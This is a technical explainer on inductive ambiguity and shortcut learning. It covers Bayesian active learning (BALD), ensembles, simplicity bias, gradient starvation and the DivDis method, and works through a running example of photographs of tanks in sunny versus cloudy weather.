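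Approximation may hurt so much because errors add up when the learner combines observations. In the path-cost example, if every cost may differ from the weighted sum by up to D, then subtracting two observed costs to predict a third can give an error of 3D, and longer combinations can be worse. The learner can no longer safely predict all the other costs from a few observations. Allowing for small errors doesn't work for the friendly tanks either. The rule "tank" is exactly right about hostile tanks and completely wrong about friendly ones, so a uniform allowance large enough to cover that error would permit any answer.

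*Online Learning with Abstention* drops realizability in a different way. It guarantees low regret, where regret is how much worse the learner does than the best rule in its set. Low regret is a sensible goal when some rule in the set is good. But if "tank" is the best rule in the set, a learner can have zero regret and still raise the alarm over every friendly tank.

In her 2016 talk on using machine learning to address AI risk, Jessica Taylor described a Bayesian approach that she had been trying. The learner has a prior Q over rules, while the rules that people actually intend follow an unknown distribution P. The *grain of truth* condition requires that, for every rule f,

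Q(f) ≥ P(f)/k.

Q may therefore underrate a rule, but by no more than a factor of k. Freund and colleagues made the same allowance for errors in the prior, writing λ instead of k. The talk includes only initial results. They suggest that a learner can do fairly well and avoid catastrophic behaviour in some settings, such as supervised learning on a stream of inputs.

Summing the condition over all the rules that fit a sequence of labels gives Q(labels) ≥ P(labels)/k. The learner's total surprise at the labels, measured as log₂(1/Q(labels)), therefore exceeds that of a learner who knew P by at most log₂ k bits, however long the sequence. If people nearly always mean "tank" and the learner gives it a probability of one in a million, then k is about a million and the excess is at most about 20 bits. Confidently answering "no" to the first cloudy tank adds about 20 bits by itself, so the bound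 limits the total excess but does not rule out that mistake.

Letting the learner ask can prevent this error. Suppose it answers only when it gives the opposite label a probability below η, and asks otherwise. Under Q, the chance that it answers a given photograph wrongly is then at most η, so under P it is at most kη. To keep this risk below 1% when k is a million, η must be one in a hundred million. "Tank", at one in a million, is well above that threshold, so the learner asks about the first cloudy tank. It also has to ask whenever any other rule with at least a hundredth of the weight of "tank" disagrees with the answer it would give, and a rule about the breeze might easily have that much weight.

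The grain of truth condition can hold even when the prior is badly mistaken, but only if the prior gives the intended rule some weight. If Q gives "hostile tank" no weight, no value of k is large enough. Taylor and colleagues suggested replacing the list of hypotheses with a joint probability distribution over the answers to all possible queries, which could give some weight to every pattern of answers. They noted that exact reasoning with such a distribution would be intractable. Also, if the weight were spread evenly, each pattern of answers for N unseen kinds of photograph would get a weight of 2⁻ᴺ, so log₂ k could be as large as N, and the learner might have to ask about every kind.

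## Measuring disagreement in a Bayesian model

A version space records only which rules are still possible. One wrong label can therefore eliminate the intended rule for good, and CAL treats a far-fetched rule exactly like a sensible one. A Bayesian learner gives each rule a probability instead. It starts with a prior p(θ), where θ stands for a rule (for a neural network, a setting of all its weights). After seeing labelled data D, it holds the *posterior*

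p(θ | D) ∝ p(D | θ) · p(θ).

If labels never contain errors, p(D | θ) is 1 for every rule that fits and 0 for every other rule, so the posterior is the prior restricted to the version space. If the learner allows for errors, no rule's probability reaches zero. Suppose one label in a hundred is wrong and the four tank rules start at 25% each. If a cloudy tank is mislabelled "no", the probability of "tank" falls to 0.5%. One correct label on another cloudy tank returns it to 25%, and a second raises it to 49.5%, the same as "tank or sunny".

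Entropy, written H, measures in bits how spread out a distribution is. Four equally likely rules have an entropy of two bits, and two have an entropy of one bit. With a uniform prior and error-free labels, the posterior's entropy is the base-2 logarithm of the size of the version space, so halving the version space removes one bit.

### From entropy over rules to entropy over labels

Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011), in *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, look for the input x whose label y will reduce the posterior's entropy most on average:

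H[θ | D] − E_y H[θ | D, x, y].

This is hard to compute directly. With 10,000 unlabelled photographs and two possible labels, the learner would need to compute 20,000 new posteriors, each covering every setting of the weights, to choose one question.

The expression is the mutual information between the label and the unknown rule, and mutual information is symmetric. The joint entropy of the rule and the label splits in two ways (everything here is conditional on D and x):

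H[θ, y] = H[y] + H[θ | y] = H[θ] + H[y | θ].

Rearranging gives H[θ] − H[θ | y] = H[y] − H[y | θ]. The learner can therefore score an input by

H[y | x, D] − E_θ H[y | x, θ],

which is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. Houlsby and colleagues call this method Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement, or BALD. It needs only the current posterior, and for a "yes" or "no" label each entropy depends on a single probability.

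### Three photographs

Suppose only the rules "tank" and "sunny" remain, with equal weight, and each allows for one wrong label in a hundred. The table gives the probability of "yes" under each rule for three photographs, with entropies in bits.

| Photograph | "tank" | "sunny" | Average | Entropy of average | Average entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloudy tank | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.92 |
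| Blurred photograph | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Sunny tank | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0 |

The learner should ask about the cloudy tank rather than the blurred photograph. The averaged prediction is equally uncertain for both, but either answer about the tank would make one rule 99 times as likely as the other. For the photograph, both rules give each label a 50% probability, so the answer would not change how likely either rule is.

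The sunny tank also scores 0, and the learner is right not to ask about it. But a photograph can also score 0 because both rules use the shortcut. Suppose the remaining rules are "sunny" and "tank or sunny", and the photograph shows a sunny empty field. Both rules give "yes" a probability of 0.99, so the score is 0, although the army would say "no". A score of 0 means that a label would not help the learner choose between its remaining rules, but it is not evidence that any of them is right.

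The original query by committee compares votes, so it would treat predictions of 0.51 and 0.49 as an even split worth asking about. BALD scores their disagreement at about 0.0003 bits. Houlsby and colleagues tested the difference with Gaussian processes, which are probability distributions over functions. On an artificial dataset with a block of noisy points along the boundary between two classes, choosing points by votes and choosing them by the entropy of the averaged prediction both did poorly. On many of the real datasets, entropy did as well as BALD, and they inferred that those datasets contained little noise.

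The score also depends on the weights. If "tank" has a posterior probability of one in a million, as it did for the committee that favoured simple rules, the cloudy tank scores about 0.0000065 bits instead of 0.92, and BALD will not select it either.

### Approximating the posterior of a neural network

A modern network has too many weights for anyone to compute its posterior exactly. *Variational* methods choose a simple family of distributions, such as bell curves centred on one setting of the weights, and use the member closest to the true posterior. *Deep Bayesian Active Learning with Image Data* (Gal, Islam and Ghahramani, 2017) uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen units during training. The method keeps switching units off when the network makes predictions, and treats each pass through the network as a draw from an approximate posterior. A *deep ensemble* is a set of networks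 trained from different random starting weights, with each trained network used as a draw. With any of these methods, the learner calculates the BALD score by averaging over a few draws.

A variational posterior can easily miss one of two rules that fit equally well. Variational methods usually choose an approximation q to the true posterior p by minimising the divergence KL(q‖p), which is the average of log₂(q/p) under q. Suppose p has two equal, well-separated peaks, one around "tank" and one around "sunny". If q matches the "sunny" peak and ignores the other, it is twice as high as p there, so the divergence is one bit. A single bell curve wide enough to cover both peaks would put much of its weight on the settings between them, where p is almost zero, and its divergence could be far larger. The best-fitting bell curve then covers only one peak. If that is the "sunny" peak, every draw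 from q gives "no" for a cloudy tank, and the score falls from 0.92 bits to about 0. Dropout has the same weakness to the extent that it acts as a variational method.

An ensemble of separately trained networks can reveal more disagreement than samples from a single training run. *Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (2019) compared the two and found that networks from one run made very similar predictions even when their weights were far apart, while networks trained from different starting points made much more varied ones. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, reports that ensembles usually have five members, because each one requires a full training run and each additional member helps less.

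Five networks are a small sample. If one training run in ten learns "tank" and the rest learn "sunny", an ensemble of five has no "tank" member 59% of the time. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) also points out that ordinary ensemble training does not guarantee samples from the posterior, so separate runs may not find rules in proportion to their posterior probability. If every run learns the easiest predictive feature, the ensemble covers only one region of the posterior.

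### What BALD saves in practice

Gal and colleagues ran an early test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They started with 20 labelled images and repeatedly added the ten with the highest scores. The network reached 5% error with 335 labels chosen by BALD, compared with 835 chosen at random. But it needed 355 labels when images were chosen by the entropy of the averaged prediction, and 295 when they were chosen for the lowest probability of their most likely label. Neither of these scores corrects for noise as BALD does, so the correction contributed little to the saving, perhaps because most of the digits are legible.

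A second test used 900 photographs of skin lesions, some of them cancerous. The network improved faster with BALD than with random selection, and after four rounds it did better than one trained on all the available images. Gal and colleagues suggest this was because BALD avoided near-identical lesions with conflicting labels. The results varied widely between the two data splits, so they are weak evidence. In both tests, the test images came from the same collection as the training images, so neither test shows whether BALD would select a cloudy tank for labelling.

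More recent evaluations find smaller savings in some fields. *nnActive* (2025) compares ways of choosing which parts of three-dimensional medical scans a person should outline. For the hippocampus, a structure in the brain, with the smallest of three labelling budgets, random selection averaged 88.07 out of 100, BALD 88.46 and entropy 88.50. Random selection weighted towards the foreground reached 88.28, achieving over half of BALD's gain without measuring disagreement. This task left little room for improvement, since even the largest budget raised random selection only to 88.96. By contrast, *Bayesian E(3)-Equivariant Interatomic Potential with Iterative Restratification of Many-body Message Passing* (2025) found that BALD matched random selection with half as many examples when predicting the energies and forces of molecules.

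BALD also loses much of its advantage when it selects many inputs at once. If the four tank rules have equal weight and the labels contain no errors, ten photos of tanks on cloudy days score one bit each, but their ten labels together still yield only one bit. Five of those photos and five of empty fields on sunny days would yield two bits. *BatchBALD* (2019) therefore scores the whole batch by the mutual information between all its labels and the rule. On MNIST, BatchBALD did about as well selecting ten images at a time as BALD did selecting one.

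Steck and Jaakkola (2002) note in *Unsupervised Active Learning in Large Domains* that the committee's size limits this joint measure of disagreement to at most log₂ M bits for M equally weighted members. They show that a committee needs at least 2ᴸ members to fully represent L independent uncertainties. The tank example has two such uncertainties, the answer for cloudy tanks and the answer for sunny empty fields, so the committee needs all four rules.

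### Does the score separate two kinds of uncertainty?

Many researchers use the formula to measure uncertainty rather than to choose questions. They take the entropy of the averaged prediction as the total uncertainty, the average entropy of the individual rules' predictions as the aleatoric part, and the BALD score as the epistemic part.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, object that the score measures conflict rather than ignorance. Suppose a learner has no information about how often cloudy tanks are labelled "yes", so it treats every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Its epistemic uncertainty by this formula is only 0.28 bits. The other 0.72 bits count as aleatoric, although the learner has no evidence that the labels are random. A learner that has narrowed the possibilities to always "yes" and always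 "no", with equal weight on each, has more information but gets the maximum score of one bit. The aleatoric estimate also changes with the amount of training data. In three of the four cases Wimmer and colleagues tested, it started high and fell as they added data, although they had expected it to rise toward its true value.

The objection is weaker when the score is used to choose questions. One label gives only 0.28 bits about a completely unknown probability, but a full bit about which of two opposite rules is right. Wimmer and colleagues acknowledge that Houlsby and colleagues proposed the score for a slightly different purpose, reducing uncertainty about the rule. Inductive ambiguity is a conflict between plausible rules, so a measure of conflict is appropriate for detecting it.

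*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports a more troubling result for real networks tested on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For all twelve ways of approximating a distribution over predictions that the paper tested, the aleatoric and epistemic estimates ranked the images in much the same order, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.99. Some correlation is unavoidable because images that people find ambiguous are also rarer in the training data, but the paper estimates that this accounts for a correlation of no more than 0.45.

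The two estimates may rise together. For example, if two networks give a blurred photograph probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7, the score is 0.12 bits instead of 0. This uncertainty is epistemic, since enough labels would show that the probability is 0.5, but it isn't about whether the army meant tanks or sunshine. A learner that ranks photographs by this score may ask many of its questions about blurred ones, especially if its committee barely represents the "tank" rule.

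Mucsányi and colleagues think the two kinds of uncertainty can still be separated by using a different estimator for each. When they paired an ordinary network's uncertainty with a measure of how far an image lies from the training data, the correlation between the two fell to 0.15. This only partly helps with detecting ambiguity, because a photo of a tank on a cloudy day can lie fairly close to the training data.

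*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) defends BALD for choosing which points to label but rejects it as a direct measure of epistemic uncertainty. It shows that, even in simple models with exact posteriors, the BALD score can be a poor estimate of how much a prediction's uncertainty would fall with unlimited data. In the same models, the score was a better estimate of how much the next label would reveal about the parameters. A learner choosing its next question needs only this second quantity, though information about parameters need not improve the predictions that matter. BALD also chose points to label better than entropy did in experiments where entropy was the better estimate of the reduction from unlimited data, though the paper does not claim that this holds in all settings.

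Shortcuts can cause the disagreement that the score measures. In *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025) sorted the digits 1 to 9 into three classes and coloured some of the training images according to class. They showed ensembles of three networks the digit 0, which belonged to none of the classes. When at least 95% of the training images were coloured, the members confidently assigned most of the zeros to different classes, and the score came close to its maximum. Without the colour, few zeros produced full disagreement. High scores can thus be a sign of shortcuts, although a person asked to put a zero in one of the three classes would have no right answer. The sign is not dependable, because the members eventually began to agree again when the shortcut was a single coloured pixel in every training image.

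## Why separately trained networks learn the same shortcut

A deep ensemble can expose inductive ambiguity only if its members learn different rules. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, who popularised the method in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation Using Deep Ensembles* (2017), varied the starting weights and the order of the training examples, both of which depend on a number called the seed. Their ensembles were less confident than single networks on images from classes that the training data lacked. A photo of a tank on a cloudy day, however, belongs to a class that the training data contain. Members will disagree about it only if some seeds produce networks that learn the rule "tank" and others produce networks that learn "sunny".

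### A digit stacked on a photograph

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) tested which rule a network learns when two fit the training data equally well. Each of their 50,000 training images has a handwritten digit from MNIST in the top half and a small colour photograph from CIFAR-10 in the bottom half. In one class a zero always sits above an automobile, and in the other a one always sits above a truck. A network can therefore classify every training image by the digit alone, just as the network in the tank story could use the weather.

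The digit half is easier to classify than the photograph half. A linear classifier, which only adds up weighted pixel values, gets 99.9% of the digits right but only 68.9% of the photographs. GoogLeNet, a larger image network, still reached 95.4% on the photographs alone.

Shah and colleagues then scrambled one half of each test image, replacing either the digit or the photograph with one from another image chosen at random. For four network designs and three choices of digits and vehicles, they scored how well the network still separated the classes, with 1 for perfect separation and about 0.5 for chance. Scrambling the photographs left every score at 1.00, while scrambling the digits lowered every score to between 0.50 and 0.54. Scrambling the photographs also barely changed the networks' raw outputs, so their confidence was nearly the same for a zero above a truck as for a zero above an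 automobile.

The same thing happens with ten classes. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) paired each digit with one kind of photograph in training and at random in testing. In testing, the predictions matched the digit about 99% of the time, even though the training labels were for the photographs.

This tendency to rely on the easiest predictive feature and ignore the others is called *simplicity bias*. It is hard to define for real images because nobody has a general definition of a feature. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* (Morwani, Batra and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason earlier demonstrations used artificial combinations like these. Shah and colleagues also built fully synthetic data, where they could measure difficulty by the number of straight pieces a decision boundary needs. Networks relied on a single easy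 feature even when 249 harder ones predicted the label just as well. They did so even when the easy feature could give at most 95% accuracy and the harder ones 100%, and trying 180 combinations of training settings didn't change this. Dropout during training didn't change it either, which suggests that methods that use dropout to produce different rules may not work.

### Ten networks, one mistake

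Shah and colleagues ran their ensemble tests on the synthetic data rather than on the stacked images. In one test, where all the features were equally hard, networks with different starting weights learned different features. Averaging five of these networks improved accuracy by about 15%, and averaging ten improved it by about 20%.

In the other test, one easy feature was noisy, so a rule based on it alone could be at most 75% accurate, while the harder features predicted the label perfectly. Every network learned the noisy feature. Ensembles of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75% accuracy because their members misclassified the same examples. Using disagreements among the members to choose questions would have produced almost none, even though a quarter of the ensemble's answers were wrong.

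Networks that differ only in seed would probably all learn the digit on the stacked images too. Four quite different network designs all did, and networks of a single design should vary less. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) also attributes the failure of ensembles to this, because each member is still biased towards simple functions.

### How the easier feature starves the harder one

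A model with two weights shows the mechanism. Let d be +1 or −1 for the digit, p be +1 or −1 for the photograph, and y be the label. The model's output is

f = 10a·d + b·p,

where a and b are the weights that training adjusts. The factor of 10 is a crude stand-in for the digit being easier. Training reduces the loss ln(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where the margin m = y·f measures how confidently the model is right. Since d and p both equal y on every training image, m = 10a + b. Gradient descent raises a at the rate 10s and b at the rate s, where

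s = 1/(1 + eᵐ).

If both weights start near zero, s starts at one half. The weight a grows ten times as fast as b, and each unit of a adds ten times as much to the output, so the digit contributes a hundred times as much to the margin m as the photograph does. When m reaches 5, the digit has contributed 4.95 and the photograph 0.05. By then the rate s has fallen to 0.0067, and both weights have almost stopped changing.

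The photograph alone would bring the margin to 5 after about 152 units of training time. When the digit is also present, the margin reaches 9.6 in the same time, but the photograph contributes only 0.1. The photograph still predicts the label just as well, but training has hardly any error left to correct.

This effect is called *gradient starvation*, after *Gradient Starvation* (2020), by Pezeshki and colleagues. Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces the usual penalty on large weights with a penalty on large outputs. Their analysis suggests this should make learning more balanced across features. In the two-weight model, the penalty would lower the final margin but would not increase the photograph's share. Every update would still move a ten times as fast as b, so the split would remain a hundred to one.

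Suppose that each seed starts the two weights at random values of about 0.01. That shifts the digit's contribution by about 0.1 and the photograph's by about 0.01, far too little to close a gap of nearly 5. Every seed therefore gives the digit's answer for a zero above a truck. If the two features were equally strong, a and b would grow at the same rate, and on a mixed image their contributions would cancel except for the difference in their starting values, so the seed would determine the answer. In a deep network, where layers multiply one another, a small initial lead can also grow into a large one.

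Starting weights can matter if they aren't random. Shah and colleagues started some networks at various distances from weights that already used the harder features, then trained them on data that included an easy feature. Networks that started close enough kept some reliance on the harder features, but even the closest came to use the easy one as well.

### A proof, and what it assumes

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves a version of this for a two-layer network. Each input is a list of d facts, coded +1 or −1. The intended rule is "exclusive or" (XOR), which gives "yes" when the first two facts differ. Neither fact predicts the label by itself. The third fact is a shortcut that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of the examples, and the remaining facts are noise.

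Early in training, the weights for the shortcut and for the XOR rule grow at similar exponential rates. But the shortcut has a head start because it correlates with the label on its own, and the additional push it gets at each step is larger by a factor of about √d. The shortcut soon determines the network's answers. As the network becomes confident on the examples where the shortcut works, the shortcut's growth slows, and the gradient that would build the XOR rule becomes exponentially small.

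The theorem covers a training run about as long as the network would need to learn XOR without the shortcut. By the end, the network correctly classifies at least a fraction 1 − d⁻ᶜ of the inputs where the shortcut matches the label, and at most d⁻ᶜ of those where it does not, for some constant c. This holds with probability at least 1 − d⁻ᶜ over the training examples and, more importantly for ensembles, over the random starting weights. The chance that any of five ensemble members does not learn the shortcut is therefore at most 5d⁻ᶜ.

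The proof assumes labels without errors, fresh examples at every step, large batches, a wide network, small starting weights and a small learning rate (the size of each training step). It also assumes that λ shrinks faster than 1/log d as the number of facts grows, so the correlation must become nearly complete. It does not rule out that the network would learn XOR with longer training.

LaBonte and Muthukumar examined that possibility with λ held constant. In an idealised calculation for a single unit of the network, the XOR weight grows at the rate

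R(λ) = 2λ(1 − λ) · ln((1 − λ)/λ)

once the shortcut has settled. If the XOR weight starts at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.05, as in their simulations, it overtakes the shortcut after about 250 steps when 10% of examples contradict the shortcut. It takes about 1,200 steps when 1% do and about 8,100 when 0.1% do. As λ approaches zero, the wait grows without limit. In simulations of whole networks with enough contradicting examples, some units learned XOR while others kept the shortcut, so a single network contained both rules.

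A larger learning rate can also reduce reliance on a shortcut if some training examples contradict it. *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility* (Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) found this effect across many datasets, including a ten-class version of the stacked images in which 10% of the training images broke the pairing. The paper suggests that large steps quickly make the network very confident, even on the exceptions it gets wrong. Suppose a batch has 90 ordinary images with a margin of 5 and ten exceptions with a margin of −5. The exceptions then account for about 99% of the loss, so the next update mostly corrects the shortcut. This mechanism cannot operate when the correlation is complete, because there are no exceptions.

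### When seeds do disagree

The random seed can greatly affect how a network performs on some inputs. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) trained sets of networks that differed only in their seed. The networks had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary held-out data but diverged on stress tests, which are designed to probe a particular weakness. For example, image classifiers varied much more on artificially corrupted photographs, and networks that grade eye disease varied more on images from a type of camera not used in the training data.

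These results are compatible with those of Shah and colleagues. Training on clean photographs gives a network no strong reason to prefer one way of handling pixelated ones, so details that depend on the seed can decide the outcome. When the image is a zero above a truck, the digit is clear and every member has learned to use it. Comparing networks trained with different seeds can therefore reveal an ambiguity between features that are about equally easy to learn, or an ambiguity about inputs where no easy feature settles the answer. It tends to miss an ambiguity in which one rule is much easier to learn than the other, as in the tank story if brightness is as easy to learn as it seems.

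Disagreement between networks trained from different seeds is therefore good evidence that the training data fit several rules, but agreement is only weak evidence that they fit just one. The disagreements found by stress tests may also be the wrong ones to ask a person about. For example, people already know that a photograph of a dog still shows a dog after it is pixelated. Labelling the pixelated photograph would help identify the more robust network, but the learner would gain little information about which of two concepts its users had in mind.

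### Asking where the model is unsure

An active learner that requests labels for its least certain predictions will skip examples where a shortcut makes it confident. Nishikawa-Toomey, Kirsch and colleagues (2026), in *Active Learning of Robust Models*, argue that such learners fail when the data contain spurious correlations. Their example is a classifier with a straight boundary between two classes, which is least certain near that boundary.

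Suppose an input has an intended feature u and a spurious feature v, and the right answer is "yes" whenever u is positive. In the labelled data the two features nearly always have the same sign, so the classifier learns to output "yes" when u + v is positive. It wrongly outputs "no" for an input with u = 0.2 and v = −1. That input is well away from the learned boundary, so the learner doesn't select it for labelling. It instead selects an input with u = 1 and v = −0.9, which is near the boundary but already classified correctly.

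This second question still has some value, because the two features favor opposite labels and the answer shows which one matters more. A network with extreme simplicity bias would choose less useful questions. Its boundary would depend on v alone, so it would select inputs with v near zero, whatever the value of u. In the tank story, these would be photographs of medium brightness, much like the useless queries Arbital predicted.

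In experiments, requesting labels where the model was unsure worked much better than requesting them at random, but fell well short of solving the problem. Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues used coloured digits, with a pool of 4,000 images in which 10% came from a source where the usual link between colour and class was reversed. They measured *worst-group accuracy*, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst. Choosing images by the entropy of the model's prediction reached 60% after about 350 labels and 70% after about 736, but never reached 80%. Random selection never reached 60%. The models used dropout to estimate uncertainty, so the comparison doesn't test deep ensembles directly.

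Their own method uses each image's source, such as the hospital or region it came from. It averages the model's uncertainty over each source and asks about images from the sources with the highest averages. The best version reached 60% after 67 labels and 80% after 427. A source's average can be informative even when the model is confidently wrong about many images from that source. But the method needs a source in which the correlation differs, and its advantage shrank as the sources became more mixed. Knowing which camera took each picture would not help, for example, if every camera had photographed tanks only in sunshine.

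### Forcing the members apart

If new seeds don't produce different rules, the training procedure can be changed to encourage them. In an early attempt, *Evading the Simplicity Bias*, Teney and colleagues (2021) trained a set of models together on the same labels and added a penalty whenever two models' outputs depended on the input in the same way. The penalty was based on the dot product of each pair of models' gradients with respect to the input features. These gradients show how much a model's output would change if each feature changed slightly.

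In the two-weight model, a member that has learned the digit has a gradient of about (5, 0.05) with respect to d and p. The dot product with a second member's gradient would be about 25 if the second member had also learned the digit, but only 0.25 if it relied on the photograph alone, with gradient (0, 5). Either second member would fit all the training labels, so with a large enough penalty on the dot product, the one that relies on the photograph has the lower total loss.

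Teney and colleagues tested this on collages of four images, each of which came from a different dataset and predicted the label in training. Ordinary training produced a model that used only the MNIST digit. With the penalty, the set also included models that used the other images. Choosing among them was a separate step that required some evidence from outside the original training distribution.

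Two networks can have different gradients and still learn the same rule. One could use the left side of a digit and the other the right side. Their gradients would have a dot product of zero because they depend on different pixels, but both networks could recognise a 0 and give the same wrong answer for every image of a 0 above a truck. To detect this, the training procedure would have to compare the networks' answers on such images.

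## Training several rules in one network, then choosing one

DivDis, short for "diversify and disambiguate", is a method from Lee and colleagues that trains a single network to give two or more answers to every input. All the answers have to match the labels on the source data, but training pushes them to differ from each other on unlabelled target data. A person then labels a few target inputs, and the method keeps whichever set of answers fits best. In the paper's running example, every cow in the source data stands on grass and every camel on sand, so a network could learn to tell apart either the animals or the backgrounds. A person can show which was meant by labelling one picture of a cow in a desert.

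### From rules to patterns of answers

Trained networks rarely fit their source data exactly, so Lee and colleagues replace the version space with a slightly looser set. If F is the set of functions the network can represent and L(f) is the average loss of f on the source distribution, the *ε-optimal set* is

F(ε) = {f in F : L(f) ≤ ε}.

For a small ε, its members give nearly the same answers to any input that resembles the source data.

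This set is infinite for a neural network, since a tiny change to the weights gives a different function. Lee and colleagues make it more manageable by using unlabelled target data and counting two functions as the same if they give the same answer to every input in the target set. With n target inputs and two labels, this leaves at most 2ⁿ distinct patterns of answers. A rule based on gun barrels and a rule based on caterpillar tracks produce the same pattern if every tank in the target set shows both. If the target set contains all four kinds of tank photograph, "tank", "sunny" and the two compound rules produce four different patterns. If it contains only photographs from the army's original two days, all four rules produce the same pattern.

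When the available data lack the needed combinations of features, it may be possible to generate them. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with Diffusion Counterfactuals and Diverse Ensembles*, a 2025 workshop paper, does this with diffusion models, which create images. It reports that at certain stages of training, these models produce new combinations of features even when the features were correlated in their training data. The method then trains an ensemble to disagree on the generated images.

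The search is still large when we count patterns. A thousand photographs of tanks on cloudy days and empty fields on sunny days allow 2¹⁰⁰⁰ patterns, and a large network could produce many of them, including some that follow no feature a person would recognise. DivDis searches for only a few, usually two, and relies on ordinary training to favour patterns that follow a recognisable feature.

### Why the answers should be independent

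A DivDis network has a shared body that extracts features from the input, followed by several *heads*. Each head is a final layer that turns the shared features into an answer. Training minimises

Σᵢ CE(fᵢ) + λ₁ Σᵢ≠ⱼ I(ŷᵢ; ŷⱼ) + λ₂ Σᵢ KL(p(ŷᵢ) ‖ p(y)).

The first term is cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, which makes every head fit the source labels. The second is the mutual information between two heads' answers across the target set, or how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. The third compares the proportions of labels that each head gives on the target set with expected proportions p(y), which can be those of the source labels. λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of the last two terms. BALD uses mutual information to choose a question, whereas DivDis changes the rules until the mutual information between their answers is low.

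Suppose the four kinds of tank photograph are equally common in the target set. If one head has learned "tank" and the other "sunny", each outputs "yes" on half the photographs, and each of the four possible pairs of outputs occurs on a quarter of them. A quarter is ½ × ½, so the outputs are independent and their mutual information is 0 bits. If both heads have learned "sunny", they both output "yes" on half the photographs and "no" on the other half, so their mutual information is 2 × ½ × log₂(½ / ¼) = 1 bit. The table gives the mutual information for other pairs.

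| Rules learned by the two heads | Share of target photographs on which they disagree | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| "sunny" and "sunny" | none | 1.00 |
| "sunny" and "tank or sunny" | a quarter | 0.31 |
| "tank or sunny" and "tank and sunny" | half | 0.12 |
| "sunny" and "tank" | half | 0 |
| "sunny" and "not sunny" | all | 1.00 |

The last row shows why Lee and colleagues don't reward disagreement alone. A rule and its opposite disagree on everything, but both depend on the same feature, so comparing them would teach a person nothing about tanks. A mutual information penalty is as high for opposite heads as for identical ones, because either head's answer determines the other's. The zero for "sunny" and "tank" depends on the two features being unrelated in the target set.

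A head can also achieve independence by giving the same answer to every target photograph, since a constant answer carries no information about the other heads' answers. It could do this and still classify the source data correctly if the network can tell the source and target sets apart, for example because they came from different cameras. The third term discourages this. If the expected share of "yes" is one half, a head that always answers "no" on the target set adds one bit to this term before weighting.

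Independence doesn't determine which features the network uses. If we also record whether it was windy, and all eight kinds of photograph are equally common, "sunny" and "windy" also have a mutual information of 0 bits. A network with two heads could learn these two rules and never learn "tank". In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) acknowledge the same limitation in their related method, whose heads may learn to disagree based on unrelated features.

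They also object that DivDis has no term that rewards confident answers. In the tank example, suppose both heads classify sunny tanks and cloudy empty fields correctly but give "yes" a probability of 50% on all the other photographs. Their mutual information is 0.19 bits, so answering 50% on those photographs is enough to achieve about four fifths of the possible reduction from 1 bit. Learning "tank" and "sunny" would still give a lower loss, but the remaining incentive to learn them is fairly weak.

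DivDis found distinct rules in a simple test on points in a square, where the labels fit both a vertical and a horizontal boundary. The two heads first learned similar boundaries, then diverged after about a hundred training steps. With 20 heads restricted to straight boundaries, it found lines that together covered the range of directions consistent with the labels. Adding heads takes little extra compute, whereas an ordinary ensemble has to train every member separately. Each training step takes about twice as long as usual because the network processes a batch of target inputs as well as a batch of source inputs.

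### Three ways to choose a head

To choose between the heads once they differ, Lee and colleagues prefer to rank the target inputs by the total difference between the heads' outputs, Σ|fᵢ(x) − fⱼ(x)|, and ask a person to label those with the largest totals. DivDis then keeps the head that gets the most of these labels right. If the heads have learned "tank" and "sunny", one correct label on a photo of a tank on a cloudy day is enough. One label was also enough for Shah and colleagues' images of stacked digits and photographs, though the experiments use 16 by default.

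The labels can also show that neither head is right. Suppose the heads have learned "tank or sunny" and "tank and sunny". They disagree about cloudy tanks, which the first gets right, and sunny empty fields, which the second gets right. With equal numbers of each, both heads get half the disputed photographs right, whereas a head that had learned "tank" would get them all right. A user could take an even split as a warning, but DivDis would keep one of the two heads.

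A second option is to label target inputs chosen at random. A person can do this before training, but many of the labels will fall on inputs where the heads agree. Lee and colleagues prove that

m = 2(ln 2N + ln(1/δ)) / Δ²

random labels are enough to find the best of N heads with probability at least 1 − δ, where Δ is the gap in error rate between the best head and the next best. For "tank" and "sunny" on the balanced target set, Δ is one half, and 95% certainty takes 36 labels by this formula. That is a generous allowance. Half the photographs are disputed, so five random labels already include a disputed one 97% of the time. Random selection becomes expensive when disputes are rare. If the heads disagree on 1% of inputs, a person needs to label about 300 to have a 95% chance of including one, whereas ranking by disagreement would put those inputs first.

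The third option requires no target labels. Grad-CAM produces a heat map of the parts of an image that most affect a network's answer. The saliency map in Dietterich's laboratory drew attention to the bubbles in a similar way. Lee and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to an image from the source data with a digit above a vehicle. Both heads gave the same label, but one map highlighted the digit and the other the vehicle. A person who knows that the labels describe vehicles can choose the second head from this one picture. Software could make the same comparison if the images come with outlines of the relevant objects.

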